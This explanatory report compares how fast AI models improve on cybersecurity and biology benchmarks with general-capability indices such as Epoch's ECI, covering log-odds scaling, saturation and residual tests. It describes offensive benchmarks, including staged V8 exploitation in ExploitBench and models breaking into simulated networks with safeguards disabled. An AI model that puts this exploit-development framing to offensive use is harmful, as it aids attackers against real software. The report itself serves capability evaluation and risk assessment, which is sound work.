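# Progress on cybersecurity and life-science benchmarks compared with general AI capability

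## What it means for a domain to lead, track or lag general capability

AI developers and government institutes test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for skills that people could misuse to cause serious harm. They pay close attention to computer security, especially finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and to biology, where they ask about pathogens, laboratory protocols and experiments that have gone wrong. Scores in both domains have climbed steeply since 2023, but so have scores in mathematics, programming and most other areas tested. It is therefore unclear whether models are improving faster in security and biology than they are in general, at about the same pace, or more slowly.

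If skill in security tracks general capability, people can use the general trend to roughly estimate when a given security skill will arrive. If security leads, people who watch only the general trend will prepare too late.

Both domains are dual-use, meaning the same skill serves good and bad ends. A model that finds weaknesses in code helps both programmers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during one competition, and notes that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Its evidence on biology is more indirect. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make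 biological weapons.

Official concern has grown since. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable available at a given date. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called this a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. The UK has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the lab as the first of its kind in the world.

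### Benchmarks, expert baselines and saturation

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Testers give the same tasks to one model after another, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Some testers also give the tasks to human specialists, whose score is the expert baseline. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. Specialists with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. Models first beat the biology baseline at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best of them exceeded it by up to 60%, which works out to a score of about 61%. Scores on the biology test could still rise by almost 40 points.

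A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. They divide the gap between the first and fifth best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, call the result R, and compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the models become indistinguishable. For a test of 400 questions on which the top five models score between 91% and 94%, the formula gives 0.88, a high degree of saturation. If the fifth model scored 70% instead, the value would drop to 0.01. The calculation doesn't use human scores, so a benchmark on which models beat every specialist can still be useful for ranking the models. When the top five all have similarly low scores, Akhtar and colleagues call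 this stagnation, because a better model may still score well above the others.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to follow a trend. It therefore combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one general-capability score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Four claims about a domain

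Statements about AI progress in security or biology often run together four claims that need different evidence:

- Models beat human specialists in the domain.
- The domain's scores rise faster than general capability.
- A model scores higher in the domain than its general capability predicts.
- A model is ahead of the domain's own past trend.

A domain leads when it improves faster than general capability over the same period, tracks when it improves at the same rate, and lags when it improves more slowly.

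AISI's biology result compares models with people. It puts models above PhD holders but does not show whether biology has advanced faster than other domains. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with an index of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, which makes it stronger in mathematics than its general capability predicts. The model does as well on mathematics as expected of one with a general index of 160, and less well on other things. Epoch scales every domain to the general index, so the five-point gap describes this model's profile against the usual pattern among models. It cannot show that models as a group are better at mathematics than at security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares a model with a trend over time, and puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, about seven months ahead of the trend in security benchmarks since early 2025.

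To distinguish the claims, suppose that one scale measures general capability, skill in tax law and skill in growing crystals. General capability and skill in growing crystals have each been rising by 15 points a year, while skill in tax law has been rising by 10.

| | General capability | Tax law | Crystal growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | – | 120 | 170 |
| Best model a year ago | 135 | 130 | 135 |
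| Trend value for today | 150 | 140 | 150 |
| Newest model, released today | 155 | 140 | 155 |

In tax law, the newest model scores 20 points above the human specialists. Tax law still lags, because its score rose 10 points in a year when general capability rose 20. The model's margin over the specialists doesn't show how quickly it improved.

The newest model scores 155 in crystal growing, five points above the domain's trend. Its general score is also 155, and one would expect a model with that general score to reach 155 in this domain. The gain therefore reflects a jump in general capability rather than a breakthrough in crystal growing. The model still scores 15 points below the human specialists.

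One model scoring above a trend is also little evidence that later progress will be faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's finding that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both significantly outperformed the institute's trend for security tasks. AISI added that it could not yet tell whether this was an isolated break. It would be one if the next models returned to the old trend, while a lasting change of speed would require several releases that moved progressively further above it.

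Both rates must cover the same period, since a mismatch can change whether a domain appears to lead, track or lag. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If a domain had kept pace with general capability throughout, but someone measured the domain before that date and general capability after it, the domain would seem to be moving at little more than half the general pace.

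There is some reason to expect domains to track general capability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that benchmark scores correlate highly, even across seemingly unrelated domains, and offers two possible explanations. AI companies may work on each domain separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure that every release improves on all of them. Or there may be an underlying factor of general capability, akin to IQ in humans. If the correlation comes from separate efforts, a company could push security or biology ahead by spending more on it, or hold it back by spending less. If it comes from a common factor, large and lasting leads should be rare. Epoch does not say which explanation is right. Either way, the correlation is loose enough to allow for surprises, and Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged",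 with systems that excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

### Why percentage points mislead about speed

A model that goes from 50% to 90% on a benchmark seems to have come a long way, and one that goes from 90% to 98% seems to have inched forward. The capability behind those scores moves differently. Epoch AI fits each benchmark with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that links a model's capability C to its expected score p:

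p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − d)))

Here d is the difficulty of the benchmark, that is, the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a is the steepness of the curve. Rearranging the equation gives a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − d)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On a given benchmark, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log-odds, wherever the model starts. The same gain in capability adds far fewer percentage points near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the range, because the curve flattens at both ends.

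A model that scores 50% gets one answer right for each one it gets wrong, so its log-odds are ln 1 = 0. At 90% the ratio is 9 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 9 = 2.20. At 98% the ratio is 49 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 49 = 3.89. The rise from 50% to 90% therefore takes a log-odds gain of 2.20, and the rise from 90% to 98% takes 1.69. The last 8 points need about three quarters of the capability gain that the earlier 40 needed, which is nearly four times as much per point.

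Comparing raw scores can easily produce a false lead. Suppose that models score 90% on a biology test and 50% on a security test of the same steepness, and that capability in both domains then grows enough to add 1.69 to the log-odds. The biology score rises by 8 points, to 98%, while the security score rises by 34, to 84%. Security appears to have moved more than four times as fast as biology, although the two moved equally. Scores also change slowly near the bottom of the scale, where a rise from 2% to 10% takes the same 1.69 increase in log-odds. On a very hard benchmark, steady progress can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then look like a sudden take-off.

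Faulty tasks make scores near the top of the scale even harder to interpret, so careful people can differ widely about how much better one model is than another. CyberGym is a security benchmark of 1,507 historical software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of them had descriptions too vague to work from, so it treats 95% as the highest attainable score. A model that scores 90% has then reached 94.7% of what is attainable. This adjustment raises its log-odds from 2.20 to 2.89, as much as a rise from 50% to 67% would.

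Steepness also varies between benchmarks, so a gain of 1.69 reflects more capability on a shallow curve than on a steep one. Converting a single test's scores to log-odds does not remove this difference. Indices such as the ECI account for it by fitting many models and benchmarks jointly.

### How a gap in points becomes months

Points on such an index mean nothing by themselves. Epoch AI fixed its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, and it could have picked other numbers. What gives a gap a meaning is the speed at which the trend covers it:

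months ahead = 12 × (gap in points) / (trend in points per year)

The newest model in the crystal-growing example scores 5 points above a trend that rises 15 points a year. At that pace, the trend would take another 5/15 of a year, or four months, to reach the model's score, so the model is four months ahead.

The number of months that a gap in ECI points represents depends heavily on which trend is used. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For models without reasoning training, the figure is 6 points a year. A gap of 5 points is therefore a little over 4 months on the faster trend and 10 months on the slower one. A security lead reported in months refers to months of security progress, and it equals the same number of months of general progress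 only if the two trends have the same slope on the same scale.

Scores are also uncertain, which makes leads or lags converted into months uncertain too. GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest ECI when OpenAI released it in April 2026, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 158.95 to 164.88. At 14 points a year, that range covers about five months of progress. In security, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with an interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. These figures put both models ahead of trend, but the intervals overlap, so the figures alone don't establish how much further ahead Mythos Preview was.

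Testers can also express a gap in months without fitting a trend, by finding the older model that a newer one matches. AISI did this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on security tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. This method doesn't require choosing a slope, but the result depends on which older models are available for comparison.

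Of the evidence on security and biology, composite indices and measurements of the length of tasks models can complete are best suited to comparing rates of progress. Simulated networks test whether a model can carry an attack through many steps, and question tests with expert baselines compare its knowledge with that of specialists. Trials with people measure whether a model helps its users. Counts of vulnerabilities found in real software are the closest to real-world use, though they also reflect how much money and effort people put into the search. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

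## How general capability indices are built and what they predict for single domains

If one underlying capability drives most benchmark scores, a model's general score should be enough to predict how well it does in security or biology, whatever its release date. The ECI can be used to test this. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper Epoch wrote with safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

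### From many scores to one number

The ECI applies the logistic curve described above to many models and benchmarks at once. If p is the score expected of model m on benchmark b, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α_b (C_m − D_b)

where C_m and D_b are again capability and difficulty, and α_b is the steepness, which Epoch calls the slope. Each model has a single capability for all benchmarks. Nothing in the equation lets a model be better at security than at law, so any such difference ends up in the noise.

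The steeper a benchmark's slope, the fewer index points it can cover. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's ECI increases from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

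Models tested on several benchmarks link the older tests to the newer ones. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. The competition problems therefore connect the other two tests, with help from the many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in capability.

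In an invented example, three tests, easy, medium and hard, all have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the medium one. Model B scores 80% on the medium test and 20% on the hard one. The log-odds of 80% are ln 4 = 1.39, which at this slope corresponds to 13.9 points of capability. A is therefore 13.9 points below the medium test's difficulty and B is 13.9 points above it, so B is 27.7 points more capable than A. A third model that scores 80% on the hard test is another 27.7 points above B, so it can be compared with A even though the two have no test in common.

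Epoch AI still includes GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag in its index, although they stopped separating the best models long ago, because they extend the index further back in time. The index has grown from about 40 benchmarks to 59, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives scores for 264 models.

Before fitting the curves, Epoch adjusts scores for guessing and puts them all on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test with four options per question, guessing yields 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75 = 0.6. Epoch also corrects for faulty questions, as it did with CyberGym. If a model has results at several levels of thinking effort, Epoch uses the best one.

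Epoch then estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, and Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so the steady rise of the index over time is not built into the method.

Scores in the middle of the range give the most precise estimates of capability. Epoch assumes that a score's random error has a standard deviation of 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where p is the score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. This error shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, but the curve relating capability to score flattens faster. Dividing the error by the curve's steepness at p gives the uncertainty in a capability estimate from one score, roughly 2σ / (α√(p(1 − p))). This uncertainty is five times as large at a score of 99% (20σ/α) as at 50%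 (4σ/α). Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

### What the points mean

The equation leaves two things open. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch settles both with its two anchor models:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

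The anchors themselves have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Only differences between scores are meaningful on this scale, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. Epoch AI explains that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though the practical consequences need not grow in proportion. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a stated probability. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months.

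Refitting with new data can stretch the scale. If new results put the two anchor models closer together in underlying capability, the 20 points between them cover a smaller difference, and all other gaps grow when measured in points. Growth rates from different editions of the index therefore shouldn't be compared.

### How fast the frontier has moved

Each model below had the highest ECI when it was released. The values for the first four models come from one edition of Epoch's data, and the value for Gemini 3 Pro comes from another.

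| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

The frontier score rose 17.4 points in the 14 months from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year since, but cautions that estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

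In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported an ECI of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. The newest figure for the frontier is 174, up from 122 with GPT-4 in March 2023. Both numbers come second-hand from Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data.

A score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5. At 14 points a year, the trend would not have reached 174 until about April 2027, so the frontier appears to be ahead of the trend. Part of that lead may come from a change in the scale, however. GPT-4 was at 125.7 in an earlier edition, 4.3 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newer figure is 8 points below. Stretching the scale would widen the gap in this way, but a new estimate of GPT-4 alone could also do so.

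Measures of general capability also depend on who compiles the index. The company Artificial Analysis averages nine tests into its Intelligence Index, on which Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 scored 60, but Fable 5 scored higher on Epoch's ECI. Gaps this small are well within the ECI's uncertainty, so a domain that seems to lead general capability by a point or two on one index may not do so on another.

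### How much one number explains

Epoch AI ranked models on each of 15 benchmarks and calculated the correlations between the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Between the ECI and individual benchmarks, the median was 0.90 and the lowest was 0.46, but the median is inflated because the ECI uses these same benchmarks as inputs.

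These correlations are weaker evidence for a common factor than they look. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two tests cover five models from 2023 and five from 2026. Both tests rank all the newer models above all the older ones, but within each year their rankings are unrelated. The rank correlation over the ten models is still 0.76, higher than the overall median of 0.73 that Epoch found. Yet this correlation would not show whether two models released in the same month rank in the same order in security and in mathematics.

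Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figures do not directly cover security or biology either. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether two domains improve at the same speed, because models can rank in the same order in both while scores rise twice as fast in one.

Principal component analysis shows how models differ beyond the common factor. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks that require acting on a computer but worse than expected at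 vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

Epoch takes this as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs over many steps, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The analysis also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which weakens the evidence further. If Epoch is right, a lead in security could be specific to one developer's models and disappear when another developer releases the most capable models.

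In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found a similar mixture using only two benchmarks, SWE-bench for software repair and GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science. Across 34 models from 10 developers, the two scores had a correlation of 0.72, so each accounts for about half the variance in the other. The slope of the relationship varied fivefold between developers. Amin treats each release's distance from the common trend line as a sign of what its developer emphasised.

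In August 2026, researchers extended the index from one ability to four and let each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores better than a single index, by about thirty times the standard error of the difference. Tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge fell under a scientific ability together with GPQA and FrontierMath, while long practical tasks fell under a separate one. This suggests that scores on biology question tests should track scores in science and mathematics, and that scores on multi-step security tasks may track those on other agentic tasks. These groupings are less certain than the gain in accuracy suggests, because only 6% of the possible scores were available and repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after the researchers built in assumptions, such as that newer models in a family tend to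 improve on older ones.

The idea of correlating dangerous knowledge with general capability is older than any of these indices. In 2024, researchers concerned about "safetywashing", the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, ran a principal component analysis on general benchmarks and used the first component to score each model's capability. They correlated these scores with results on dozens of safety tests, including a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Scores on that test rose closely with general capability. This fits the view that performance in these domains tracks general capability, but the study predates reasoning models, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out an attack or rescue a failed experiment.

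### Leads and lags as residuals

A model's skill in a domain can be written as C + s, where C is its general capability and s is positive when the model is better in the domain than its ECI implies. The log-odds of its score on a domain benchmark are then α(C + s − D), where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with skill. If general capability explains most of the differences between models, s is noise, and models with the same ECI should score about equally well whether they came out in 2024 or 2026. Otherwise, s rises over time if the domain is progressing faster than general capability and falls if it is progressing more slowly.

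The natural test of whether a domain is keeping pace with general capability is to convert its benchmark scores to log-odds, regress them on ECI, and plot the residuals (actual minus predicted values) against release date. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 log-odds per ECI point and its domain outpaces general capability by the equivalent of 5 ECI points a year, the residual grows by 0.5 each year. After two years, a model whose ECI implied a score of 50% would score 73%.

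The test can miss such a lead entirely if it is applied only to frontier models, because their ECI rises almost linearly with time. In this example, general capability grows by 15 points a year and the log-odds rise by 0.1 × 20 = 2 a year. The regression would attribute all of that rise to ECI, giving a slope of 2/15 = 0.133 instead of 0.1 and flat residuals, so the domain would look like one with a steep benchmark.

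To separate the two, the sample must include models that have the same ECI but different release dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 with an ECI of 130. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, came out ten months later with 129.9. In the example above, GPT-4.1 nano should be about 4 points ahead in the domain, enough to raise a score from 50% to 60%. With enough such pairs, one can put the date into the regression itself:

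log-odds = k + β × ECI + γ × date

The domain's lead is then γ/β points a year (0.5/0.1 = 5 in the example), and a negative value means a lag. But this method uses small models from one company as substitutes for large models from another. If small models perform worse in biology than their ECI predicts, the comparison will understate biology's progress.

Measurement error in the ECI has the opposite effect. Newer models are generally better, so release date partly compensates for errors in the index's estimate of a model's general capability. γ then includes some of the general progress, which creates a false lead.

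Sparse data also make the estimate less precise. One edition of the ECI covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks, but Epoch AI had only 1,123 results, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Suppose that a security benchmark has scores for ten models, spread evenly over two years, and that the scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. If ECI and date were unrelated, the standard error of γ would be about 0.25 a year, equivalent to 2.5 ECI points a year. A true lead of 5 points a year would then be only about two standard errors from zero. ECI and date are in fact correlated, which makes the standard error larger.

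Saturated tests especially distort the residuals of the newest models. On a test with 40 tasks, going from 20 correct answers to 21 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 38 to 39 adds 0.72, so one lucky answer near the top counts seven times as much as one in the middle. If the last two tasks are faulty and no model can solve them, scores stop at 95% while the ECI continues to rise, and the domain appears to fall behind. Restricting the regression to scores between 10% and 90%, as Epoch does when it decides which models to admit, avoids the worst distortion but excludes the latest models on many tests.

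Epoch AI pointed out in April 2026 that the acceleration in general capability since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and wanted more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. A program can check whether a model has solved a security exercise, but checking an answer in practical biology can require a laboratory experiment, which takes time and materials. This gives some reason to expect security to keep pace with the general index and practical biology to lag behind it, even if a common factor explains most of the differences between models.

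### When the index contains the domain

If a security benchmark contributes to the ECI, comparing it with the index partly compares it with itself. Of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists, two are dedicated to security (Cybench and ExploitBench) and none to biology. Four benchmarks that cover many subjects include biology questions: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and ScienceQA.

The overlap for security is small, but it can matter for individual models. A model can enter the index with as few as four scores, and if one of those four is from Cybench, a quarter of the evidence about its general capability comes from a security benchmark. Refitting the index without either benchmark before running the regression would solve this.

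The overlap with biology is harder to remove. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight in the first component of Epoch's principal component analysis, so scientific knowledge is central to what the index measures. This is partly why a biology knowledge test will tend to track the ECI. Dropping every benchmark with science questions would remove much of the general index along with the biology.

Indices for single domains introduce a further circularity. For mathematics, for example, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes the difficulties and slopes of the mathematics benchmarks from the general fit, then re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. The resulting values can show that a developer's models have moved from below expectation to above it, but they cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than other domains over the long run, because the method scales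 every domain to the general pace.

Suppose general capability rises by 15 points in a year and the log-odds on a mathematics benchmark rise by 3. The general fit will give the benchmark a slope of about 3/15 = 0.2, and dividing the gain by that slope converts it back to 3/0.2 = 15 points. If the log-odds had risen by only 1.5, the slope would have been about 0.1 and the gain again 15 points, so fast and slow domains both appear to keep pace with general capability.

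Epoch's Cyber-ECI, which adds security benchmarks that the general index lacks, uses the same scaling. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, built by the ECI method from biology evaluations, is fitted separately and shares no slopes with the general index, but its makers still have to choose a unit. If they set the same two models to the same two values, the biology index would, by construction, rise exactly as fast as the general one between those models. Comparing speeds between domains directly requires a unit that does not come from the scores, such as the hours a skilled person takes to complete the same task.

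## Security benchmark scores combined into one index

Because Epoch AI scales the Cyber-ECI to match the pace of general capability, the index cannot show whether models' security skills have improved faster than their general capability over several years. It can still show a sudden jump in one model's security skills. In June 2026, Epoch used it to check Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The value of this check depends on the benchmarks in the index, which test very different tasks.

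### From puzzles to working exploits

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the tasks from four professional-level competitions. The model gets a description, some files and a Linux machine on which it can run commands. In one task, it has to find a user name and password in the files, then get past a one-time-password check by sending a true/false value that the program wrongly accepts. Zhang and colleagues rate each task by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. Without hints, none of the eight models they tested solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

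*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real software rather than puzzles. Its vulnerabilities come from 188 projects. Google's automated testing service found all of these vulnerabilities, and programmers have since repaired them. The model receives the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-on benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities that also covers finding the flaw and writing the repair.

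A crash proves that a flaw exists, but it does not give an attacker control of the machine. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in 40 web applications. The model succeeds if it causes any one of eight kinds of damage, such as reading protected files or gaining extra privileges.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym ends, giving the model an input that already triggers a vulnerability and two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs the model's own code on the target. The flag is stored where only unauthorised code can reach it, and a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw. Of the 898 vulnerabilities, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The main results are for targets with standard defences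 switched off.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object to pass-or-fail scoring because it hides where a model gets stuck. They chose 41 flaws in V8, left every defence on, and divided exploitation into 16 steps. A model first has to reach the faulty code and cause a crash. It then has to read and write memory inside V8's sandbox, a region meant to contain the damage from such flaws, and then outside it. Finally, it has to take control of the program and run arbitrary code. Software checks each step. For example, to test whether a model can read memory at will, the grader puts a random number at some address and checks that the model's code returns it. The model sees the official fix and has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

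AISI's private capture-the-flag suite has four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice tasks correspond to less than a year of human experience, and expert tasks to more than ten years.

### How far the scores have climbed

Among the later scores in the table, the Cybench figures come from *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks. The expert-tier figure comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the CyberGym figure comes from Epoch AI. The 100% on ExploitBench is OpenAI's own claim, as reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

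| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10% (early 2024) | 82% (November 2025) |
| CyberGym | 17.9% (Claude Sonnet 4, 2025) | 74% (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
| AISI, apprentice tier | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (late 2025) |
| AISI, expert tier | 0% (before April 2025) | 73% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| ExploitGym | 17.5% (Mythos Preview, May 2026) | – |
| ExploitBench | top step on 18 of 41 flaws (Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

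Lee and Brumley cite a first CVE-Bench result of up to 13%. Later scores come from OpenAI, which runs only 34 of the benchmark's 40 applications, so its scores do not form one series with that first result.

Mythos Preview essentially saturated both Cybench and CyberGym, according to Epoch AI. AISI's suite is nearly saturated too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solves all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. ExploitBench seems to have gone from hard to saturated in about four months. ExploitGym was still far from saturated in May 2026, when the best model solved fewer than one task in five.

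Most models scored below 25% on Cybench through late 2024, and scores rose steeply in the second half of 2025. The shape of the logistic curve does not fully explain this. Going from 10% to 25% adds 1.1 to the log-odds, and going from 25% to 82% adds 2.6, so models made more than twice as much progress in the second year as in the first.

Cybench's tasks are public, however, so models may have seen the solutions in training, and some of the scores cover only a subset of the tasks. Irregular also has a private set of tasks. On its hard tier, the best models available at each date averaged near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this rise because the tasks are private, but the scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools, also changed over that period.

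AISI's scores depend on how much text a model may process. AISI gave recent models up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt on the two lower tiers and up to 50 million on the upper two. A model that scored 73% on expert tasks therefore had a higher token limit on those tasks than on apprentice tasks.

ExploitGym's time limit has a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Opus 4.7 may have solved fewer because it stopped sooner, after an average of 14 minutes per task compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The average number of model calls per task ranged from 54 for Opus 4.7 to 444 for GPT-5.4. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time for this reason.

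### Fifteen benchmarks on one scale

The June 2026 edition of the Cyber-ECI uses the six benchmarks above and nine others. Three of the nine, from AISI, OpenAI and Irregular, test multi-step attacks, mostly on simulated networks. The rest include a set of 405 Ethereum smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Only one of the rest, from Microsoft, deals purely with defence. The index mostly measures exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into unauthorised behaviour, and includes little on finding weaknesses.

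The benchmarks use different scoring rules. Most report the average success rate of single attempts, but OpenAI treats one of its simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would score about 81% under that rule. This distorts the index little as long as every model is scored by the same rule, because the benchmark then gets a lower difficulty rating in the fit. OpenAI changed the setup of its capture-the-flag tests between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch separates the results from before and after the change.

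Epoch also has to decide what counts as a perfect score. It suspects that its 95% cap for CyberGym is still too high. Frontier models crash the program more than 95% of the time, counting crashes from any flaw. Many of their failures are therefore probably crashes caused by a flaw other than the intended one, and the instructions do not make clear that such crashes earn no credit.

Nobody has shown that all 898 vulnerabilities in ExploitGym can be exploited. The benchmark's developers told Epoch privately that 60–70% probably can be with the defences off, so Epoch treats 65%, or about 584 tasks, as the maximum score. This raises Mythos Preview's score from 17.5% to 26.9% (157 successes) and GPT-5.5's from 13.4% to 20.6% (120 successes).

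The exact cap makes little difference here. Applying the cap widens the gap between the two models from 0.32 to 0.35 in log-odds, and a cap of 50% would widen it only to 0.39, so Epoch's results change little with any cap of 50% or more. An error of a few points in the cap matters far more on CyberGym, where the best models score near the ceiling.

Epoch fits a straight line to security scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of that line, and GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and the smart contract tests, where it exploited every contract.

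Even in exploit development, Mythos Preview's lead varied by target. On ExploitGym, it exploited more flaws than GPT-5.5 in ordinary programs (107 to 71) and V8 (38 to 27), but fewer in the Linux kernel (12 to 22).

### Why early comparisons disagreed

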